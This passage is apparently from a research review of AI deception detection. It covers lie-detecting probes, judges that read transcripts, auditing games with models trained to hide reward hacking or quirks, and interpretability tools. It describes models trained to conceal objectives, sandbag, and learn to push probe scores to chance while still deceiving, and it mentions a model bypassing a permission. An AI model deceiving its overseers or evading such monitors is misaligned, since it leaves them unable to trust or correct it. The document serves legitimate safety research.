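Kumar concludes from the failed transfers that these models have no single direction for deception. The paper also argues this from the fact that the direction along which activations vary most is poor at separating lies from honest replies. That is weaker evidence, because a linear probe also uses a single direction, and it separated the two almost perfectly within each dataset.

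### What the detectors respond to

A detector that works on one kind of lie and fails on another is probably detecting something that accompanies only the first kind. Kumar found that the instruction to lie is a likely candidate. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" factual examples, the model had given the right answer even though its prompt told it to lie. The probe flagged these as readily as successful lies. For the largest model, its AUROC was 1.000 on lies and 0.998 on correct answers given under the instruction to lie.

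The probe therefore detects the instruction to deceive, or possibly an intention to follow it, rather than a false statement. Kumar thinks the instruction is the more likely explanation. A developer could still use such a probe to detect when someone has told a model to deceive. But a model that learned a hidden goal in training would have no such instruction in its prompt.

Hopkins and colleagues tried a more flexible detector, fine-tuning the model itself to answer yes or no when asked whether it had lied. They collected lies in 12 settings, including flattery, deliberately bad chess and false explanations of an answer. They then trained Gemma 3 models on half the kinds of lie and tested them on the rest. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Further training did not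 close the gap, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

How well a detector worked on new kinds of lies depended on how similar they looked to the lies it was trained on. A detector trained on false denials of an ability also worked on deliberately bad chess moves, where the model again pretends to be less able than it is. Training on some forms of flattery helped with other forms. Training on factual lies did not help with role play, even though in both cases the model contradicts its stated belief.

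A model may also lack the information it would need to report some of these lies. In one setting, the researchers used examples to teach a model that a star marks the right answer, then put the star next to a wrong one. The model chose the starred answer and justified it from the subject matter without mentioning the star. If the process that produces the explanation has no information about the star's effect, training cannot teach the model to report that effect. Hopkins and colleagues did not test this directly, but it would fit another of their results, that models judged a transcript better when asked about "the AI" than when asked about themselves.

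### Attempts to make detectors transfer better

If detectors fail because their training data is narrow, more varied data should help. Kumar tested this by varying the style of the model's replies, using eight prompts with instructions such as to answer like a pirate, in slang or in a robotic manner. On the largest model, a probe trained on ordinary replies fell from an AUROC of 0.99 to an average of 0.49 on the styled replies. Another probe, whose training data included four of the styles, scored 0.98 on the other four.

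Most of that recovery came from a change of layer. Kumar picked a new layer for the second experiment. At that layer, a probe trained without the extra styles already averaged 0.92 on the four unfamiliar styles. The change of layer accounts for about 0.44 of the improvement and the extra styles for 0.06. The extra styles still helped, at least with the same kind of lie told in a new manner, but this result does not show that variety helps with new kinds of lie.

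The evidence is mixed on whether training on more varied lies helps probes generalize. On Llama, *The Geometry of Lies* reports that probes trained on a single dataset averaged 0.73 on the other five, while probes trained on five datasets together averaged 0.85 on the sixth. Hopkins and colleagues found no such benefit from combining datasets. The choice of datasets may explain the disagreement. In four of the six sets used for Llama, the prompt encourages or instructs the model to lie, so the held-out set usually resembled at least one of the training sets.

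*The Geometry of Lies* mainly studies a method that needs no labelled lies. A model plays deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and honest ones, such as a fact checker. The difference between the average activations for the two groups gives a direction that can serve as a probe. After the study added characters who pretend not to know things, along with honest counterparts, the resulting direction transferred better than probes trained on a single dataset for three of four models, with AUROC higher by 0.09 to 0.18. On the fourth, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, its AUROC was 0.11 lower.

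But on false denials of knowledge, the method mostly responded to the wording. A version built only from the added characters flagged 88% of the lies, but also 95% of the replies in which Llama truthfully said that it did not know. A stricter test used only replies that read "I do not know the answer." On these, the three main versions had AUROCs of 0.71 to 0.72, within the range that random directions reached.

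A direction built by contrasting questions the model can answer with questions nobody can answer scored 0.79 on the same replies. It also worked on Mistral, but it worked only narrowly on Qwen and failed on Gemma, where there were only 34 lies to test. Identical replies make a good test because a detector cannot succeed by recognising their wording, although the questions still differ.

Another response to failed transfer is to give up on a universal detector and build detectors for particular kinds of deception, as Natarajan and colleagues argue. Cooney and colleagues trained a single probe on the more varied data from Natarajan and colleagues and found that median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Results varied greatly between models, rising from 0.84 to 0.92 on Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 on Qwen 3.5 27B. This is evidence against better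 data being a simple fix, but the experiment did not test a set of separate probes.

EleutherAI also favours several narrow probes, perhaps using a language model to determine when each is relevant. Its contest entry used a linear probe only when the transcript involved tools and the text contained no factual claim to check.

A rule like this is necessary because false alarms add up. If ten probes each flag 1% of honest replies and their errors are independent, about 9.6% of honest replies will trigger at least one probe. Separate detectors also cover only the kinds of deception that someone has thought of and collected examples of.

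### From prompted lies to trained ones

Nearly all the lies so far came from prompts. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on both prompted lies from 31 models and lies from their 13 model organisms. They trained new versions of the detectors for every model, including every organism, but the lies used for training were still prompted ones about simple facts. To train the follow-up probe, which reads a model's activations as it answers whether it lied, they prompted the model to misstate which country a city is in. Some prompts then told it to confess when asked, and others told it to insist on the lie.

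The test used questions about the organisms' hidden behaviour, such as whether an organism knew the user's gender, and control questions about things it had no reason to lie about, such as whether it knew the user's age. All three detectors that do not read written reasoning did much worse on this test than on prompted lies.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
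|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

These medians may understate the drop for the follow-up probe. On the two base models from which Cooney and colleagues made the organisms, the probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on prompted lies.

The chain-of-thought judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the model organisms, partly because the researchers had kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed its hidden belief. It scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two base models.

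### Bad thresholds and lost signal

The deception probe still scored most trained lies higher than honest replies, but the threshold Cooney and colleagues had set on everyday chat no longer separated the two groups. The organisms' replies to questions about themselves evidently fell in a different range of scores from everyday chat.

A rough calculation can separate the two problems. If the scores of lies and honest replies each form a bell curve of the same width, the AUROC determines the best balanced accuracy that any threshold could give:

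best balanced accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUROC of 0.75 gives 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.62 gives 0.59.

About half of the deception probe's fall from 0.85 to 0.52 would come from a weaker signal and half from a badly placed threshold. The follow-up probe was already at 0.65, so it would gain little from a better threshold. The unrelated questions would still perform poorly at any threshold. These estimates are approximate because the published figures are medians over different organisms.

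A better threshold would not make the deception probe reliable either. Under the same assumption, a threshold that flagged only 1% of honest replies would catch about one trained lie in twelve. Results on prompted lies are better but still weak. *The Geometry of Lies* reports tests of six detectors on four models, with thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest replies in each dataset. No detector caught more than 47% of the lies on average for any model.

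A different experiment helps explain where the signal went. Cooney and colleagues also gave the gender instructions to the model Qwen 3.5 27B in a prompt, with no extra training.

On that prompted version, balanced accuracy was 0.50 for the deception probe and 0.51 for the unrelated questions. Both failed before any training, so something about this kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The follow-up probe scored 0.85, with an AUROC of at least 0.90, so its failure on the trained organisms probably came from the training.

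The two failures need different remedies. Better examples of prompted lies might help the deception probe, but the follow-up probe already works on the prompted version and would need examples from models that have learned to lie. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a varied set of model organisms. Their experiment covers only the gender secret and one base model, so the explanation could differ for the organisms that underperform in maths or invent citations.

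### Judges that read the transcript

The strongest results in these tests often came from language models that read text. Hopkins and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, a large open model, reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when they asked it about lies, with no fine-tuning. Gemma 3 27B ranged from 0.46 to 0.80 depending on the lie and the wording of the question. GPT-5 had assigned the labels, so some of the larger model's success may come from agreement between language models about what counts as a lie.

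Such judges depend heavily on what the transcript contains. Cooney and colleagues' judge scored 0.95 or more on prompted lies from many recent models that write out their reasoning. On four older models that do not, including Llama 3.3 70B, it scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while the deception probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. A wrong answer to a trivia question may be a lie or a mistake, and without the reasoning the judge had little evidence to tell which. The lack of written reasoning probably also explains part of why the judge did better on more capable models, since the four older models were among the least capable in the test.

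EleutherAI got good results from text by having a judge model, Qwen 3.5 9B, check facts. The judge was much smaller than the models it examined. It first answered the question itself without seeing the suspect model's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, and finally decided whether the reply was deceptive.

On the harder of the contest's two validation sets, a judge instructed to count any confident false claim as deceptive reached an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.56 for the organisers' simple judge. Adding signals from the suspect model's internals raised the average only to 0.90. But with those instructions, the judge would also flag many honest mistakes.

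EleutherAI then built a dataset in which the text should have given no clue to whether the model was lying. It took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and gave all 120 the same reply, an apology for not knowing the answer. Three judges could still tell the false denials from the true ones, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. The judge's own ability to answer the question was a better predictor, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Language models learn from much of the same text, so they can often answer the same questions.

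That shortcut works for trivia, but a judge cannot look up whether another model has a hidden goal. In EleutherAI's tests, judges did no better than chance when models denied things about themselves. EleutherAI also points out that an AI agent on a long task can mislead people by leaving things out, without making a false claim that a judge could check. A high score in a contest made up largely of factual lies is therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch either kind of deception.

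### One clue among several, or grounds for a claim about belief

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors, and these failures matter less for the weak one, that a detector will be one useful tool among several. A moderate signal is enough for that, because someone who sees an unusual score can read the transcript, ask more questions or try another tool. They also note that a model could have a harmful goal without being aware enough of it to report it. Such a model could answer honestly and still be dangerous, so investigators would have to look for the goal directly however well the detector works.

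The argument for the strong hope, that we can make confident claims about a model's beliefs, is that the most dangerous models may need to be aware of their goals to pursue them over many conversations without getting caught. A single harmful action could be a mistake that the model won't repeat. Evidence that the model also believed it had a harmful goal would give us much more reason to expect it to try again.

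Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden goal and would lie about it if asked. The model denies having one, and a detector checks the denial. Suppose the detector catches 35% of such lies and flags 5% of honest denials, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.65, the same as the follow-up probe's on trained lies. If the detector flags the denial, the probability of a hidden goal rises from 20% to 64%, which is a good reason to investigate further. If it does not, the probability falls only to 15%.

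To bring it below 5%, the detector would have to catch at least 80% of such lies with the same false alarm rate. Asking ten questions instead of one helps only if the detector's errors differ from question to question. If training has removed the trace the detector relies on, it may miss all ten lies.

The calculation also assumes that the detector's error rates hold for the model under investigation, but Cooney and colleagues did not train any of their organisms to evade detection. Kumar cites work by Gupta and Jenner in which a model learned to lower a probe's scores to chance while its outputs stayed deceptive. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well out of reach for current methods but that the weak hope remains plausible. To get closer to the strong hope, they propose training models directly against the detectors, in contests like the one the FAR.AI workshop group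 rated highest.

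## Interpretability tools on planted and on natural behaviour

A lie detector returns a verdict or a score, so researchers can count its mistakes. Many interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a model's internals, return a description instead, such as "the user is probably a native Russian speaker". A description can be true and still useless, because anyone reading the transcript might have noticed the same thing. Researchers therefore measure whether a tool helps someone find the right answer. They run the same investigation with and without it and compare the results:

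uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Testing whether an interpretability tool works requires cases with a known answer, such as models with planted behaviours. Researchers call the test an auditing game when the investigators don't know what the planted behaviour is.

Casper, Li and colleagues applied this idea to image classifiers in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 faults in a network, one of which could make it label a picture containing a fork as a cicada, and measured how well various tools helped people identify triggers such as the fork. They also tested 16 tools meant to highlight the parts of an image that a network's decision depends on. Even on images that contained a trigger, most of these tools struggled to beat a simple edge detector, which uses no information about the network.

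Marks, Treutlein and colleagues introduced the game for language models in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means earning high scores in training without doing what the developers wanted, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Two of the study's techniques need no access to activations. One makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, and the other has it continue raw text outside the chat format. In these modes, a model may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

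Three of the four teams succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. Four teams are also too few to measure what any one tool contributed, and a team cannot repeat the investigation once it knows the answer. Later researchers have mostly used AI agents as investigators, because an agent can repeat the same investigation hundreds of times.

### Three tools that describe activations

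A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space, called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. For any token, the tool outputs a list of labels, such as "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the dictionary can have gaps, and that someone still has to work out what a list of labels means.

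Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles, which answer questions about another model's activations, on about a million examples. These were questions about a model's system prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and exercises in predicting nearby tokens. None of the examples came from models with planted secrets, but the oracles still named a Taboo model's secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used model internals.

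Oracles are hard to evaluate because activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text. According to *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), an oracle can do well on many tests by reconstructing that text and answering from it. Such answers would be no better than those of someone who had read the transcript. The Taboo test is less vulnerable to this problem because the secret word never appears in the text.

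Natural language autoencoders describe a model's activations in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score them by how much of the variation in activations a second model can reconstruct from the descriptions, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8. They found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several tokens. The descriptions also became more informative during training, as measured by tests such as inferring a user's occupation. But they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of those tests, so the test results do not show that the tool reveals anything that reading the text would not.

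### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare tools on a wider range of planted behaviours. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each show one of 14 behaviours. One version always flatters the user, another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Some behaviours appear in many ordinary replies and others only in particular contexts.

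The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, with example transcripts and with synthetic documents. They then trained a milder and a stronger version of each model not to confess. The milder version used only examples of evasive replies, while the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and in 12 of the 13 conditions it also had one extra tool. It ended with ten guesses and succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. Ten guesses are generous, particularly for a common fault like flattery, but the agents without an extra tool also got ten. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

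With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools did not use activations. In each, a helper model wrote up to 100 varied inputs, ran the target model on them and gave the agent the results. Success rose to 58.0% when the target continued raw text, 53.2% when it wrote the user's messages and 51.6% when it continued a reply that the helper had begun. Without the helper, the same three techniques were no better than chat alone, with success rates of 34.5% to 35.0%.

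Five tools used the model's internals: sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, the logit lens and two forms of steering. Their average uplift depended on how the models had been trained.

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average uplift from the five internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
| Synthetic documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
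| Example transcripts | Milder | Less than 1 point either way |
| Example transcripts | Stronger | −3.8 points |

On the hardest models, those in the bottom row, nine of the 12 extra tools made the agent perform worse than it did with chat alone. None improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

Some individual results were much better. On one of the easiest models, which is sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders, 14 with activation oracles and 15 with each of two helper-based tools. But averaged over all behaviours, sparse autoencoders helped little on any of the four groups of models.

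The best tool also worked partly because of how the behaviours were planted. Having the model continue raw text led to the right answer in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training and 82.6% with the stronger. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own quirk will readily write another such document. There is no reason to expect this from a model that acquired a hidden goal without being trained on documents about it.

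### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

The agent failed to use good evidence from several tools. In two thirds of the runs where it could make the model continue raw text, it never did. In one case, the sparse autoencoder's labels pointed to competitive programming, which was closely related to the planted habit of writing code that only passes specific tests. The agent then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the habit.

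Other tools distracted the agent from approaches that worked. One form of steering, meant to make the model more honest, often made it confess to faults it did not have. The agent spent time investigating these, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Uplift therefore depends on the investigator as well as the tool, and a better investigator might get more from the same output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve.

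They also found a fault in their models after the first round of experiments. Some models trained with the stronger method would finish a reply and then invent the user's next message. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they checked, and they traced it to errors in the training data. They corrected the data, retrained the models and reran the experiments, and the figures above come from the rerun. The main results still rest on a single base model and on behaviours planted by narrow training.

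Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their natural language autoencoders, which AuditBench did not include, on the model from Marks and colleagues' game. Agents with the tool found the root cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without it, and could do so without seeing the data that had produced the behaviour. All three tools had now had some success on planted behaviour.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

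In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the same three tools on behaviour that arose naturally. Several of these researchers had helped develop activation oracles or natural language autoencoders, so they had no obvious reason to want the tools to fail.

Nobody knows the true cause of a natural behaviour, so the researchers tested predictions instead. A good explanation should help someone predict what the model will do if part of the prompt changes, and researchers can check the prediction by making the change. Their automated pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), works in four steps.

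1. The target model answers each of several thousand prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. A language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and looks for unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It writes a yes/no question that defines the behaviour.
3. An agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways to find out what causes the behaviour. The target model answers each edited prompt 30 times, and a separate model applies the yes/no question to every reply.
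4. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation, and the researchers keep the well-supported cases.

Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth, because many of the agent's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They count the claim as true if the edit changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it changed the rate by at most 15, and they drop the items in between.

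These gaps make the labels fairly secure. With 30 replies on each side, the standard error of the difference is at most about 13 points, so an edit with no effect would almost never appear to move the rate by 50 points. A label of "false" is slightly less secure, because an edit with a real effect of 30 points would appear to move the rate by 15 or less roughly one time in ten. Karvonen and colleagues also had another agent repeat the edits, and dropped the roughly 10% of claims that did not hold up.

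### The randomNum example

In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min and returns

floor(r × max) + min

where r is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" means rounding down. If max is 10 and min is 2, the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9. Adding 2 gives a result from 2 to 11. Gemma said that the function returns values from 2 to 9, and it made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 replies.

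The agent then renamed the two parameters to a and b and changed nothing else in the code. The mistake appeared in 1 of 30 replies, a fall of 83 percentage points, so the claim that renaming changes the behaviour is true. Gemma had apparently relied on what the original names suggested rather than on what the code does.

The agent's other edits help to rule out different explanations. Applying the two thresholds to them gives the following results.

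| Edit | Mistakes in 30 replies | Change in points | Claim that the edit matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | – | – |
| Rename the parameters a and b | 1 | −83 | True |
| Rename them multiplier and offset | 3 | −77 | True |
| Ask the model to look for bugs | 13 | −43 | Dropped |
| Rename them upper and lower | 17 | −30 | Dropped |
| Add a comment explaining what they do | 22 | −13 | False |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 28 | +7 | False |

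The false claims are plausible. Someone who had read only the transcript might well expect an explanatory comment to fix the mistake, and the agent considered each of these edits promising enough to test.

### No uplift from any of the three tools

The predictor in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8, read a transcript and a claim and estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the conditions with a tool, it could also send that tool up to five requests, such as asking an oracle about part of the transcript. After filtering out vague and confounded cases, Karvonen and colleagues had 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B and 1,497 about Alibaba's Qwen3 8B.

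No tool improved the predictions for either model. A repeat of the test on the Gemma claims used predictors from OpenAI and Google. The table shows each predictor's AUROC.

| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
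| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

Most of these differences are tiny, but two of the tools clearly made Gemini worse. Karvonen and colleagues tried allowing more requests and more tokens per request, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings for each tool. Neither change produced any improvement. The tools also didn't help on the unfiltered claims or on a version of Qwen3 8B that wrote out its reasoning.

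The tools did affect the predictor's answers. The natural language autoencoder changed the predictor's answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will make no difference". Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

In one of the failures, a user asked what kinds of goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site. Gemma looked up the goals of a channel called "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default removed the behaviour. With the transcript alone, the predictor had correctly judged that this edit was more likely than not to matter, with a probability of 0.56. But xqc is also a well-known streamer, and the autoencoder's explanations repeatedly mentioned famous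 streamers. Given these explanations, the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen the channel because it was famous, and lowered the probability to 0.32.

### Concepts without causes

The streamer explanations mentioned a relevant concept but not the reason for Gemma's choice. Karvonen and colleagues think this is typical. For 479 true claims, they had a language model search the autoencoder's explanations for any explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found such a statement for three of the claims, or 0.6%. When the search covered the explanations for every token in the transcript, including tokens the predictor had not asked about, the figure rose only to 1.2%.

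Weaker clues were common. A second search found at least one supporting clue for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, finding a clue raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 61%. Most of the clues repeated what was already visible in the transcript, and adding them to the transcript-only prediction changed its AUROC by 0.001.

The causes may be missing because the activations don't contain the relationship between a feature and a behaviour, in which case researchers would have to study the model's weights or the connections between its parts. Or the activations may contain it, but current tools fail to reveal it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and training better tools of the same kind could help only in the second case.

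### Unusual traces in planted cases

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that auditing games are easier because a planted behaviour often adds something to the activations that is unrelated to the conversation. To find a Taboo model's secret word, an investigator can list the concepts that are active as the model begins its reply and pick out any that are not in the prompt. The same approach does not work for randomNum because the names "max" and "min" are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations is not unusual.

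The AuditBench results partly fit this explanation, since internal tools helped most on document-trained models, and narrow training on documents can leave strong traces. However, narrow training cannot fully explain the Taboo results, because 90% of those models' training data was ordinary chat. The secret word may stand out simply because the model is using a secret that isn't in the prompt. A hidden goal that arose naturally could stand out for the same reason, and CHIVE has few if any cases of such goals.

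Natural behaviour can also leave unusual traces. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the autoencoder's explanations mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before anything in the prompt suggested it. They suspected faulty training data, and later found examples in which a foreign prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language.

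Karvonen and colleagues question how much the tool contributed even there. They described this behaviour and three others from the same paper to two older Claude models, without giving the causes, and asked for five hypotheses each time. For the language switching, the published cause was among the first three guesses in 10 of 10 attempts with one model and 6 of 10 with the other. The tool may still have helped the original researchers choose between hypotheses, but CHIVE measures that skill, and the tool did not improve performance on its cases.

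### Whether predicting edits is the right test

Anyone who can run a model can see the effect of a prompt edit by making the edit, so nobody needs an interpretability tool to predict it. Karvonen and colleagues accept that their test is only a stand-in for questions that can't be checked this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. They argue that any test with known answers will have this weakness.

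The stand-in differs from real use. Most CHIVE behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a short story, whereas developers use these tools to investigate behaviour such as writing code to fool a grader. A model may represent deception more distinctly than it represents the influence of a parameter name. Karvonen and colleagues also let the tools read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor was supposed to predict.

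It is also unclear how much better a predictor could have done, since some effects may be impossible to foresee without running the edit. At least a little improvement was possible, because when Karvonen and colleagues trained the two Qwen models on tens of thousands of these claims about themselves, the trained models beat Opus on the unfiltered claims by 0.015 and 0.033 AUROC. Their advantage did not seem to depend on special access to their own internals, since another model trained on the same data did equally well in a separate test.

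The most important objection is that developers often want to know what a model believed, which is different from what would have changed its behaviour. For example, one claim in Anthropic's published safety assessments is that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. An autoencoder could be right about that and still not help predict what an edit would change. Karvonen and colleagues reply that the claim is reassuring only if the model would have stopped had it thought the bypass was wrong, which is a prediction about a changed situation. They conclude that causal claims based on these tools are "suggestive evidence" until someone tests them by changing the prompt or the activations.

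They also note that most case studies in these assessments don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the evidence came from the tool. The comparison would take little work to add, since a second investigator could read the same transcript and write down an explanation before seeing the tool's output.

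## When agreement between two methods counts as evidence

When nobody knows whether a model has a hidden goal, investigators can run a second detection method and see whether it agrees with the first. Agreement is persuasive only if the methods tend to make different mistakes. If both methods confuse fiction with lying, they will agree that an honest model is lying when it writes spy stories.

The condition the methods need to meet is called conditional independence. It holds if, for someone who already knows the truth about a case, one method's error gives no information about whether the other has also made one. For lies, this means

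P(both flag | lie) = P(first flags | lie) × P(second flags | lie)

and the same has to hold for honest replies. The verdicts themselves don't have to be unrelated. Two accurate detectors will agree most of the time because both respond to the truth, so a high rate of agreement cannot show whether they share their errors.

### What a second alarm is worth

Suppose 1% of models have a hidden goal. Each of two detectors flags 80% of these models and 10% of the others. The table shows what to expect among 100,000 models.

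| Evidence | Flagged models with a hidden goal | Flagged models without one | Probability of a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 800 | 9,900 | 7% |
| Two alarms, independent errors | 640 | 990 | 39% |
| Two alarms, the second detector repeating half of the first's false alarms | 640 | 4,950 | 11% |

The odds of a hidden goal start at 1 to 99. An alarm multiplies them by the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, which is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A second independent alarm multiplies them by 8 again. In the bottom row, the second detector flags half of the models without a hidden goal that the first flagged, so its alarm multiplies the odds by only 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. Its overall false positive rate is still 10%, so researchers who tested the two detectors separately would not notice that their false positives overlap.

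Shared misses matter when investigators want to rule out a hidden goal. If the initial probability of a hidden goal is 20%, a negative result from one detector lowers it to about 5%, and a negative result from a second, independent detector lowers it to about 1%. But if the second detector misses every hidden goal that the first one misses, the probability after two negative results is about 6%, which is no lower than after one.

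Researchers can measure how often two detectors make the same errors by testing them on cases where the answer is known. They take the honest cases that the first detector flags and count how many the second flags too. If the second flags 10% of all honest cases but 50% of those the first flagged, the errors overlap. Two methods that make separate errors on easy cases may still fail together on hard ones.

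### Language models often share mistakes

Many researchers use a panel of language models as judges, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven families. The models had to decide how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it or contradicts it. A hundred people had answered each question, and Kohli treated their majority answer as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

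n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. On the main dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many judges joined the panel, it could never be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6, unless the new ones were less correlated with the rest.

All nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 questions, and they were right on 90.9% of these. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of their unanimous answers. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0% and the best single judge 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

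Many of these questions divided the human annotators, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But models also make the same mistakes on exam-style questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

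Choosing models from different companies does not guarantee that their errors are independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model from Google and one from Writer, a smaller company, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two models. More accurate models also tended to share more errors, so panels of models may become less independent as models improve. Asking one model repeatedly also adds little information. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings from the same model carried as much information as one or two independent ratings.

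These results all concern language models that answer the same questions from the same text. A method that uses other evidence, such as activations, may share fewer of their errors, but researchers would have to measure the overlap.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Doctors often have to evaluate a new test against an older one that also makes mistakes. Walter and Irwig warn against treating one source, such as a senior doctor's diagnosis, as infallible, because this distorts the error rates estimated for everyone else. Each time the senior doctor is wrong and a junior is right, the junior's correct diagnosis is counted as an error.

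Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, found a way to estimate the accuracy of both tests without knowing who is ill. Doctors give both tests to people from two populations, one of which has more of the disease. In each population, they count how many people test positive on both tests, on only the first, on only the second and on neither. The total is fixed, so three of the four counts are free to vary, which makes six free counts across the two populations. There are also six unknowns: a true and a false positive rate for each test, and the share of ill people in each population. Each count gives an equation. For example, if p is the share of ill people, the share who test positive on both tests should be

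p × TPR₁ × TPR₂ + (1 − p) × FPR₁ × FPR₂

Hui and Walter tried this with two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a US school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. They estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second had the disease, and that the two tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases. The study that supplied the sanatorium data had also measured the miss rates directly, in 362 patients with a positive laboratory culture for tuberculosis, and found 3.0% and 3.3%. These are very close to the estimates, although the same patients may appear in both calculations.

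The method depends on three assumptions:

1. The two populations have different shares of ill people.
2. The tests' errors are conditionally independent.
3. Each test is equally accurate in both populations.

It also requires some reason to believe that the tests are better than chance, because the same counts always fit a second solution in which the ill and healthy groups are swapped and the tests are usually wrong. This is a practical concern for lie detectors, since some probes score honest replies as more likely to be lies than actual lies on unfamiliar datasets.

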